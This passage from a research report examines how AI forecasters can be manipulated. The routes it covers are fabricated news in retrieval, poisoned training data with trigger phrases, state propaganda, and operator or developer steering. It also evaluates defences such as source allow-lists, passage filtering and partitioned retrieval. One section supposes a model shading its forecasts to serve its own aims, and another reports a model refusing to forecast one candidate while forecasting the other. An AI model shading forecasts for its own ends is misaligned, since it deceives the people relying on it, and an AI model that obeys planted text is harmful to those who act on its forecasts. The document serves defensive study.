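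There are no good figures for how much trading is automated. Kalshi's public trade data contain no user identifiers, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026), so outsiders can't tell which trades came from the same account. Polymarket's records identify wallets, but wallets don't match people one to one, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that several people may share one.

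*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the largest 1% of wallets on Polymarket accounted for 79.2% of the total amount traded, counting both sides of each trade. Some of these wallets probably belong to bots, but others may belong to wealthy bettors or professional firms.

Even a reliable count of bots would not show how many could trade on a false article. Many trading programs post offers to buy and sell without forecasting the event or reading the news. Professional market-makers often use such programs, but they had only a limited presence in prediction markets in June 2026. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?*, reported that a few, including Jump Trading and Susquehanna, were trying these markets, while most were holding off.

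### Testing a forecaster's reliance on prices

Anyone who controls what an AI forecaster reads can check its independence by asking the same question with and without access to prices:

1. Choose a question on which the market price seems likely to differ from the AI's own estimate.
2. Run the forecaster several times with the current price in the prompt.
3. Run it several more times without the price. Block prediction market websites and remove articles that quote betting odds.
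4. Keep the model, the date and all the other evidence the same, and compare the average forecasts.

The results give an estimate of the weight on the price:

*w* ≈ (forecast with price − forecast without price) / (price − forecast without price).

If the AI forecasts 40% without the price and 56% when given a price of 60%, its forecast moves 16 of the 20 points toward the price, so its estimated reliance on the price is 0.8. The formula is unreliable when the price is close to the AI's forecast without it, because the forecast will barely change whether or not the AI relies on the price.

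Repeated runs are necessary because the forecasts vary by chance. With nine runs of each kind and the 6-point standard deviation from the earlier example, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. A 16-point difference would be clear evidence of reliance on market prices, but a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. At $8 a run, the 18 runs would cost $144. Testing several questions would cost more but give a better estimate, since a system may rely on prices more for some subjects than others.

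A variation is to run the forecaster twice on the same question, with a different market price in the prompt each time. If raising the price by 20 points raises the forecast by 16, the weight is again about 0.8. This imitates a manipulated price directly, but it works only if the system can't look up the real one.

Removing the market price from the prompt is safer than telling the model to ignore it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six small, older models and found that higher numbers in a prompt generally led to higher estimates, though the size of the effect varied a lot. Newer models may resist this better, but a user who removes the price doesn't need to rely on that.

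Removing the market price can make forecasts less accurate, as it did in Alur and colleagues' test on 76 questions. It may therefore be worth keeping a high weight on the price when the market is liquid. The forecast without the price is the more useful second opinion when someone could move the market for a few dollars.

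## Bias and outside influence inside the model

An AI forecaster can give distorted forecasts even when it is given no false news or market prices, because the model itself may be biased. Some biases arise by accident during training. Others may come from people who plant text in the training data, or from the company that develops or runs the system.

A manipulator can exploit a model's accidental biases without tampering with the system. For example, someone who knows that a model overestimates the chance of dramatic events can ask it whether a government will fall and publish the answer.

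### Biases that nobody planned

Several models tend to overestimate the probability that a question will resolve "yes". In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without letting them search. On average, their probabilities were too high by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively.

Suppose a model adds 12 percentage points to the probability of whatever outcome a question names, and a law has a 50% chance of passing. If a user asks whether the law will pass, the model answers 62%. If the user asks whether it will fail, the model also answers 62%, which implies a 38% chance of passing. The wording therefore changes the implied chance of passing by 24 points. Real biases are less regular than this. The models may have overestimated the chance of unusual events, which many forecasting questions are about,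 rather than favoring yes answers in general.

Reading more news can strengthen a model's lean toward yes. Only 15% of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved yes, but a small model's average forecast was 20% with no retrieved documents and 46% with three to five. Questions with more coverage may also be more likely to resolve yes, so comparing the same 500 questions with and without search is a fairer test. The average forecast was 33% without search and 49% with it. Adding five balanced articles raised the average by about another 4 points, so a manipulator might be able to raise a forecast slightly without publishing anything false.

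News has mixed effects on larger models too. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, on 150 questions from 2025, both without news and with up to ten news extracts. The extracts raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions from 40% to 68% but lowered it on entertainment questions from 64% to 44%. Each category had only 25 questions, so chance could explain some of these changes.

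The models' explanations show what went wrong in some cases. One model correctly forecast that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on June 13, then switched to yes after reading about record highs. Another correctly rated it unlikely that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer after reading headlines suggesting that a rise was likely. Someone who wants a high forecast could therefore wait to ask until a week of headlines has made the event seem likely.

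Extra news can also change how a model interprets a question. Karkar and Chopra asked a model whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. With no news, the model answered correctly. When the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, the model answered as if the question were about truckers. A manipulator could exploit this by leaving an abbreviation unexplained.

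### Political and national leans

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared predictions from nine model set-ups with five polls from the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine overestimated how many voters viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two versions of GPT-4 predicted well above 80%. Errors about Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Web search did not consistently improve the predictions.

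These models are now old, and a candidate's popularity is not the same as her chance of winning. A political lean in a model's opinions may also be weak evidence of a lean in its forecasts. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that 66 models all fell in a narrow centre-left region on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, but concluded that the measured lean depends on the test.

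*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of a national lean. It used 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine, 65 of them on whether one side would take a particular place. With only basic market data, three models' estimates of the chance of Russian capture averaged 2.0 percentage points above the later market price. When the researchers added English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments, the gap grew to 3.4 points. The market price was 3.5 points too high compared with what happened, so the models' error was probably larger than these gaps.

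When the added material moved a forecast towards Russian capture, the change was in the wrong direction 64–72% of the time. A fourth model, whose training data included the outcomes, was wrong about as often, which suggests the problem lay in the sources. In their reasoning, the models wrote 77 times that Russia "advances into" territory, but never wrote this about Ukraine. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias towards Russian capture in all three models but did not reliably make their forecasts more accurate.

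Khandoga and colleagues also reversed the questions and found that the wording did not explain the error. Asking a question both ways can therefore reveal a bias towards answering "yes", but it may miss a bias towards one side of a war. The error appeared without the researchers planting false articles, so a government might also be able to shift forecasts by influencing the tone of genuine coverage.

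### False documents in the training data

Developers train large models mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much false text an attacker would need to poison a model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

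Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when trained on 250 of these documents, but not when trained on 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so a bigger training set gave no protection.

A similar trigger could in principle lower a forecast whenever a question mentions a certain company, but the experiment did not test beliefs or forecasts, which may be harder to change. In a related test, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

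*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested false beliefs more directly. The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 statements for each false fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct tests of that fact, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time.

The models then played a game in which each answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. Compared with training on true statements, training on false ones raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The rule could correct one wrong answer per game, which may have hidden part of the effect.

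A forecast combines many pieces of information, so it is more like the game than the direct question. A planted belief may therefore change forecasts much less than it changes factual answers. It may also be harder to find, because direct questions can miss it. After a smaller dose of false statements, one model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games. In 26 of those, it still preferred the true capital when Tian and Rizoiu tested the fact directly.

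An attacker also has to get false text past the developers' filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. When software extracted the text of those pages, 71.9% of planted comments survived, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. The chance that a comment on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

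0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on comments that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models picked up the preference, but ordinary fine-tuning removed most of it from the larger ones. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Commercial models are far larger and might keep even less, but the difference in size is too great to extrapolate safely.

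Poisoning the training data is also slow, because months can pass between collecting the text and releasing the model. It is better suited to biasing a model on lasting questions, such as which aircraft maker is safer, than to spreading a lie about next week's vote. An attacker who wants to spread that lie would do better to plant an article in the search results.

### Propaganda written for models

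The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network apparently aimed to flood training data rather than attract human readers. The paper describes a model whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda.

Some of this material has reached Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 of the network's English-language articles in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so the share is tiny, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of documents may matter more than the share.

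Developers may still filter out pages that Common Crawl has archived. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. It could not do the same with text from another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of that campaign's pages. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the test could not show whether models have learned from them.

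A test of four chatbots in April 2025 found little sign that the network was succeeding. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that the chatbots supported false claims in 5% of 416 answers, whereas NewsGuard had reported 33%. They cited Pravda sites almost only when asked about details that reliable outlets had not covered. This is less reassuring for forecasting than for ordinary use, because a manipulator can choose an obscure question. The chatbots could search the web, so the test cannot separate what they learned in training from what they found online.

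Ordinary state media may have had more influence on models than websites written for them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of documents in the Chinese part of a widely used training dataset matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the time its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

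Commercial models show a similar pattern. Human judges compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75% of cases. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. But anyone who knows about it could ask for a forecast of a government's stability in that government's language, though whether this would make the forecast more optimistic is untested.

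### What developers and operators can change

After a model has learned from the web, developers can influence it in post-training, when they teach it how to answer users. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after this stage. They described disputes between two countries and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral about China before post-training and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's country or region. Chance could easily produce that count (p = 0.125), but the size of the shifts is stronger evidence of a pattern (p = 0.032). The French model Mistral favoured France only when the researchers asked in French.

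Bladon and Bent blame post-training for these leans, while Waight and colleagues blame the training data. Both may be right, since Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their test might miss a lean already present before post-training. The source matters for security because outsiders can publish web pages that may end up in the training data, but only the developer controls post-training.

None of this shows that a developer meant to favour a country. A clearer case of steering occurred at xAI. Waight and colleagues note that the company acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had directed the chatbot towards a particular political topic. That case concerned the chatbot's conversation, not its forecasts.

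Developers can also make a model refuse to forecast. Parikh and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict Harris's popularity but did predict Trump's. They suspect that such refusals came from deliberate election safeguards. Even a well-meant safeguard can leave the public with a forecast for only one candidate.

The operator of an AI forecaster can change its results without retraining anything. For example, Lu and Zhang's stricter instructions and article selection lowered their model's average forecast from 49% to 39% on the same questions. A dishonest operator could add a similar instruction only for questions about one company, or change the statistical correction at the end, and the list of sources would still look normal.

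An exchange has less freedom than an AI operator to distort its forecasts. If it displayed a false price and let people trade at that price, traders would profit at the exchange's expense. The exchange controls the rules and the resolution, but those apply to everyone, whereas an AI operator could secretly give the model different instructions for different customers.

### Learning from false resolutions

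Some developers train models on resolved questions and reward forecasts that match the official result. If that result is wrong, the training rewards the wrong answer. Polymarket's contracts on Ukrainian towns depend on front-line maps, which Khandoga and colleagues point out are expert assessments rather than direct observations. The altered map of Myrnohrad shows that such a map can be wrong when it is used to settle a bet.

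For a group of similar questions, the single forecast with the best average Brier score is the share that resolved yes. Of the 65 territorial questions, 3 (4.6%) resolved yes. If one more were falsely resolved yes, the total would be 4 (6.2%), and a model trained only on these questions would learn to forecast about 1.5 percentage points too high. One false resolution would usually matter much less in a training set of thousands of varied questions.

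A deliberate attack might be more efficient. When Souly and colleagues added poisoned examples during fine-tuning, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Those examples contained a trigger phrase, however, and nobody seems to have tested whether false resolutions can affect an AI forecaster in the same way.

False resolutions would also be hard to notice in a track record. If the same false results appear in the test questions, the model gets credit for predicting them. Developers could avoid this by training on market prices instead of resolutions, but the model would then learn any distortion in the prices.

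### Forecasts shaded by the model itself

A model might also skew its forecasts to serve its own aims, for example by exaggerating a danger so that people act on it. Oesterheld and Hudson found that ordinary scoring rules can reward this in theory, but researchers have not shown that a working AI forecaster does it.

Some errors could be mistaken for a hidden motive. Alur and colleagues found that models often forecast 95% even when the outcome was certain, with explanations such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe." This caution pulls forecasts towards 50% regardless of who benefits, and the researchers think it probably comes from training on human feedback.

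If a model were shading its forecasts, they would err in one direction when the model or its developer had something at stake, but not on similar questions about other companies. Even that pattern could come from the developer's post-training. The model's written reasoning might not identify the cause, since Sarfati and colleagues found that it does not always reveal what influenced a forecast.

| Route | Has anyone shown it in forecasting? | Other evidence |
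|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question or wording that suits the model's lean | Partly: researchers have measured leans, but not how much a manipulator gains | Answers about governments vary with the language of the question |
| Poisoned training data | No | Gibberish after a trigger, false capitals, preferences between companies |
| Propaganda and state media in training data | No, although slanted news in the prompt has shifted forecasts | More favourable answers about governments |
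| Post-training by the developer | No | Leans towards the developer's country or region |
| Instructions from the operator | Yes, in an honest test that also changed article selection | Grok's political steering |
| False resolutions in training | No | Inferred from how scoring works |
| The model's own aims | No | Theory and simulations |

### Why averaging several models may not help

Someone who distrusts one model could average the forecasts of several, but this helps less if the models make the same errors. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. Under the earlier formula for correlated errors, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters are equivalent to 2.1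 independent ones, and a hundred to 4.8.

However, the figure of 0.77 exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters choose unrelated numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the questions resolve yes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, because neither can foresee the outcomes. The models in this test had no access to news, so ignorance may explain much of their shared error. All three leaned towards yes, which is better evidence of a common bias.

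Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because researchers can count how often models choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

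Using models from different companies only partly reduces the risk of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but that more accurate models do too. Someone who picks the top few models from a leaderboard may therefore get less variety than expected. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a shared directional bias in models that gave trading signals, even though the researchers queried each one separately.

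Shared weaknesses also let one attack work on several systems. Lu and Zhang used a small model to write false articles and tested them on a forecaster built on a model from a different family. Five false articles flipped 76% of eligible forecasts to yes, while balanced articles flipped 32%.

Traders in a prediction market can differ from one another more than AI forecasts do. They read different sources, and a trader who is sure the others are wrong can bet more. In a simple average of ten AI forecasts, a single correct forecast has only a tenth of the weight.

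The Ukrainian markets show that a price can be biased even when traders differ from one another. But someone who followed better sources could have profited from the error. If a "no" share cost 90 cents and was worth 93.5 cents, the expected return was about 4%. Nobody earns anything by correcting the same bias in an average of AI forecasts.

This advantage will shrink if traders rely on the same few models. Spiro looked for early signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but that could be because forecasts were generally moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot. There may be an earlier sign in the stock market, where trading in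 companies that are hard to analyse became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, according to research cited in *Unanimously Bullish*.

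## Protecting an AI forecaster and what it costs

Averaging several models gives little protection if the same false article skews all their forecasts, so an operator has to control the text the models receive. The operator can accept articles only from known publishers, remove passages that look fabricated, or keep any one article from reaching most of the system's runs. Each of these defences stopped a simple attack in experiments. Most of them also make the forecaster miss or underrate some genuine news, whether or not anyone is attacking.

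### Restricting the sources

The simplest defence is an allow-list of publishers whose articles the forecaster may read. Lu and Zhang limited their system to the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in its archive, out of about 10,600. Five false articles from obscure websites flipped 74% of eligible forecasts to yes without the list and 14% with it, which is only slightly more than random variation alone flipped. The list did not reduce average accuracy on days without an attack, when the Brier score was 0.248 with it and 0.250 without.

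This protection depended on the publisher's name being correct. In an archive collected from the web, the name may be only a label supplied with the article. When the same five articles carried the names of listed publishers, they flipped 77% of forecasts, so the list had no effect. An operator therefore has to verify where an article came from, for example by downloading it from the publisher's own website.

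A verified source can still carry a false story. Zhang and Stadie did not test an allow-list, but they point out that it would probably admit paid press-release services, which anyone can use. They cite a fake 2021 press release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, whose price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. In 2015 someone filed a false takeover offer for Avon in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database, and Avon's shares rose 20%.

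A shorter list of sources would be safer, but it would leave out more of the local newspapers and specialist sites that may be the only ones covering an obscure question. The quality of the search also affects accuracy. On ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues' forecaster scored 0.123 without search, 0.122 with their weakest search method and 0.114 with their best (lower is better). An operator who cuts the sources too far could lose most of the improvement from search.

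### Removing passages that look fabricated

In passage filtering, a model checks each retrieved passage separately for signs that it was made up, and the system forecasts only from the passages that aren't flagged. In Zhang and Stadie's test on stock questions, the filter removed 99.7% of the false articles and cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, not far above the 17% that random variation produces.

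The filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages, so a forecaster that normally reads five passages would keep about 3.3 of them on a day without an attack. It removed 47% of the genuine articles that the researchers added as fresh news. The model cannot check events that happened after its training data ended, so surprising real news looks much like invented news.

With no false article present, filtering changed 27% of the forecaster's decisions (up, down or too small to act on). Running the system again without the filter changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about 9 percentage points. It mostly made forecasts less confident, and only 37% of the confident ones stayed confident and on the same side. Accuracy did not measurably fall, but the test could not have detected a drop of a few points.

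The share of genuine passages wrongly flagged depends on which model does the filtering. When Zhang and Stadie tested the models as judges, GLM-5.3 Flash caught 92% of the false articles and wrongly flagged 20% of genuine passages. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all the false articles but wrongly flagged 68% of genuine passages.

The filter relies on a false article looking false as a whole. It removed only 35% of false articles in which almost all the text was genuine, and such articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. That is less than half the effect of a fully invented article, so filtering at least leaves manipulators with a weaker attack.

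Operators should not assume that a commercial filter will catch false news. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can screen retrieved documents, but according to Zhang and Stadie, they check for hidden instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant text instead.

Lu and Zhang tried filtering out machine-written text using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Their false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that discarded 5% of genuine articles removed every false one. However, when the false articles were less predictable, the filter caught only 31% of them, and the rest flipped 67% of forecasts.

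Detecting machine-written text is also the wrong goal, because honest news organisations use language models too and people can write false stories themselves. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, a different detector placed 226 of 230 machine-written false articles within the normal range for genuine news.

### Limiting how many forecasts an article can reach

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed the method behind partitioned retrieval in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their system divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers in a way that limits any one group's influence. For some questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct no matter what a limited number of false passages contained. The system answered 71% of one set of questions correctly without an attack, and the proof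 covered 38% of the set. They mainly studied one false passage among ten, and they note that no method can work reliably if false passages outnumber the useful genuine ones.

Zhang and Stadie's version divides the whole archive into eight parts. Eight runs each search a different part, and the system reports the median forecast. Suppose the forecasts are 38%, 40%, 42%, 44%, 46%, 48%, 50% and 52%, with a median of 45%. If a false article raises the 44% forecast to 90%, the median rises only to 47%, while the average would rise to about 51%. But if false articles raise five of the forecasts to 90%, the median also rises to 90%.

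The reversal rate was 82% when all eight runs read the false article and 14% when partitioning confined it to one run. This comparison overstates the benefit of partitioning, because in ordinary use the runs would not all find the article. When the systems searched for themselves on ForecastBench questions, the reversal rate was 22% with a single search and 14% with partitioning. Random variation alone reverses about 9% of forecasts in a system that takes the median of eight runs.

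On days without an attack, partitioning changed 21% of decisions, compared with 9% for re-running the forecaster without partitioning. It also reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. If only one outlet has reported a true story, the report reaches just one run, so a partitioned forecaster will react slowly until other outlets cover it.

Partitioning relies on false material reaching only a minority of the runs. When the archive contained four false articles about the same event, the share of runs that read at least one rose from 14% to 36%. The reversal rate with partitioning was 38%, no better than the 33% without it.

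Lu and Zhang tested a similar defence that makes one forecast from each document and one from no documents, then takes the median. On days without an attack, it improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because their small models overestimated probabilities when they read many documents together. One false article flipped 18% of forecasts to yes, fairly close to the noise floor of 12–13%. Five false articles flipped 52%, because about five of the seven forecasts were then based on false articles.

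### Why web search rules out partitioning

An operator can divide an archive among agents only if it controls the search index. A web search engine searches the whole web for every agent, so ten agents can all receive the same false article even if they write their own queries. The systems that Zhang and Stadie found most exposed, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, both search the web.

Operators of such systems could still divide up the documents after the search, as Lu and Zhang did. But because the search returns the articles that best match the question, false articles written for that question may already be the majority. Zhang and Stadie suggest isolating sources instead. For example, each agent could use a different set of publishers, so that a false story would affect only the agents whose publishers carried it. Nobody seems to have tested this on a forecaster, and a story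 that many outlets copied would still reach most agents.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence designed for web search. A model answers the question from each document separately, and another model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If two sets are the same size, it keeps the one with higher search rankings. The mathematical guarantee holds only if at most one document in five is false. The method also relies on search engines making it hard for a manipulator to reach the top results, which is more plausible for popular questions than for obscure ones.

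This method has another problem in forecasting. Honest reports about the future often disagree, so a consistency check could throw out the only article that mentions something important. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested this kind of check on four document collections, where it removed 42% of the genuine documents.

### Filtering and partitioning together

An operator who owns the archive can filter the passages within each partition. In Zhang and Stadie's test, each forecast used eight runs that retrieved five passages each, so it required 40 calls to the filter and 8 to the forecasting model, 48 in all. The table shows the reversal rates; the rate from random variation is about 9%.

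| False articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented | 38% | 11% |
| 4 mostly genuine | 17% | 7% |
| 8 mostly genuine | 18% | 14% |
| 16 mostly genuine | 26% | 18% |

Combining the filter with the median worked well against four articles because the filter removed nearly all the invented ones and the median limited the effect of those that got through, which were mostly genuine. The protection was weaker against 16 articles. The 18% figure is uncertain because the test used only 42 questions, and its difference from the noise floor could be due to chance. The decisions provide clearer evidence, since 17% of them changed under attack, compared with 9% in a plain re-run.

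The combined defence changed 29% of decisions on days without an attack and discarded 39% of genuine passages. The share of forecasts large enough to act on fell from 38% to 24%. The defence might suit an investor, who can skip a trade, better than an official who has to decide either way.

The extra computing is cheap by comparison. Zhang and Stadie paid about $0.003 for a forecast from a single search, so 48 calls of that size would cost about 14 cents. A larger system has more to check. If each of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents reads 22 passages, filtering them all takes 220 calls. At the same rate, that would add as much as 66 cents to a forecast that cost 26 cents.

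### Why average accuracy gives no warning

An operator who waits for forecasts to get worse before turning on these defences could miss an attack. Zhang and Stadie showed in their stock test that false articles can leave average accuracy unchanged, because a manipulator who doesn't know the outcome pushes forecasts in the right direction about half the time. They found the same on ForecastBench's stock questions, where accuracy was 55% without false articles and 56% with them.

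Outcomes also arrive too late to protect anyone who has already acted on the forecast. If there is a liquid market, a gap between the forecast and the market price can give an earlier warning. Otherwise, the operator has to examine the passages used to make the forecast.

### Verifying where documents came from

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 64 papers mainly about attacks on systems that retrieve documents, but only four mainly about protecting the document collection or tracing bad answers to their sources. The evidence for these protective measures is therefore limited.

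Digital signatures could provide the reliable publisher names that Lu and Zhang's allow-list lacked. A publisher would attach to each article a code that only the publisher can produce but anyone can check. The check would fail if someone altered the article or put the publisher's name on a different one. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) describes two similar systems that already exist, one from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity for images, video and audio, and one called sigstore for software. A signed article could still be false, because the signature only shows who published it.

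*SMSR* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents' stored memories, makes a theoretical argument that a system must record a document's origin when it first stores the document. According to the paper, a fixed filter that judges only a document's content cannot guarantee protection against every attack, because some fluent false text will always pass it.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a simple version on a system that answers questions about building regulations. The most effective defence accepted only documents on an approved register. It kept the text of false documents from the model, but some of their claims still reached it through descriptions the software wrote while indexing those documents. An operator should therefore check documents before indexing them, not just before showing them to the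 model.

A register cannot distinguish a false new document from a genuine new regulation. This is a bigger problem for a forecaster, which depends on news that nobody has had time to approve. A register would work better for material that changes slowly, such as laws, past election results and economic statistics.

### Counting independent sources

A false story would be harder to plant if it needed several independent sources to change a forecast. But counting articles is not enough, because outlets often copy each other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

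Some models treat these copies as confirmation. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of false claims about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical reports. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance. In a simulated news stream, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut the share of copied lies it accepted from 57% to 33%. It still accepted 50% of true claims, down from 51%.

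A strict rule that every claim needs two sources did much worse. The copy detector that Metales and colleagues used recognised 92% of lightly edited copies. If there are ten copies, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%.

An undetected copy counts as a second source, so the rule accepted 57% of the copied lies. It also rejected half of the true claims in the simulation because they had only one source.

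Reworded copies are harder to recognise. The detector, which compared wording, found none of them. A test that compared names, dates and numbers caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of real articles that journalists had based on the same source.

In general, the text of several reports cannot show whether they are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of three analysts who predict that a company will default. They may have separately examined its accounts, bank payments and suppliers, or all read the same credit report. In an experiment with AI agents, software estimated the number of sources by grouping similar reports. Its count depended strongly on the reports' wording but barely changed when the true number of sources changed fourfold. A reliable count needs records of where each report got its information.

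*GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence that groups similar documents and removes suspicious groups. It may also remove genuine documents that agree with each other, and it works less well when the search finds only a few false documents.

### Discounting single-source events and tracing forecasts

Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events reported by only one source. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor sometimes identified such events but had no rule for handling them. Suppose the forecast is 40% without the reported event and 70% with it. If single-source events get half weight, the forecaster would publish 55% until an independent source confirms the report.

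A forecaster that discounts single-source news will miss some news that is true and important. Elon Musk's announcement of the Grok 4 release date was strong evidence because he controlled the release. An operator could exempt statements by people who control the event, after verifying that the statements are authentic. But those people can also mislead. George Santos controlled whether he attended the State of the Union address, and he posted misleading statements about his plans while trading on them. Nobody has measured how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by discounting single-source events.

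Keeping a record of which passage decided each forecast would let a person check the right article before acting, though it would not prevent an attack. The model's written explanation is a good first place to look for that passage. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the invented event was the stated reason for 95% of forecasts from a single search and for about 80% of individual forecasts within the larger systems.

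The operator can then run the forecast again without the passage that the explanation relies on. If the forecast falls from 70% to 45% without that passage but stays near 70% when any other single passage is removed instead, that passage probably determined the forecast. Each version needs several runs, so if the system reads dozens of passages, it makes sense to start with the few that the explanation cites.

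### An acceptance checklist

An operator should test the complete system on a private copy of its archive, never by publishing false news. Published results for a defence are a poor substitute for this test. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations and found that 12 did not report how often the defence removed genuine documents at the settings used. At least eight used false passages that contained the exact question, which made the passages unusually easy to spot. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from such passages, one published filter missed 76% of them, up from 19%.

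Measuring a reversal rate of about 15% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 200 forecasts that initially disagree with the false article. The operator should repeat the tests after changing the model, the instructions or the search provider.

The limits below are starting points. Even Zhang and Stadie's combined defence would exceed the limit for days without an attack, because the share of decisions it changed was 20 points higher than with a plain re-run. An operator may have to relax that limit for forecasts where manipulation would be especially harmful, and the limits on reversal where a quick response to news matters more.

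| What to test | Result to require | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| One invented article, then several | Reversal rate within 5 points of the noise floor | Exposure, reversal rate and noise floor for each model version |
| Articles that are mostly genuine | The same limit | Which of these articles the filter kept |
| Days without an attack | At most 10 points more changed decisions than a plain re-run | Every passage removed, and the share that were genuine |
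| Genuine breaking news | At least two-thirds of the response without the defence | Time from publication to the changed forecast |
| An article with a false publisher name | Rejection before indexing | Verified web domain or signature, and time of arrival |
| Several copies of one report | No more effect than one copy, apart from random variation | Which articles the system counted as one source |
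| A past forecast chosen at random | Staff can find the deciding passage and re-run the forecast without it | Question, search queries, passages, instructions, model version and every run's forecast |

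## Choosing and combining the two

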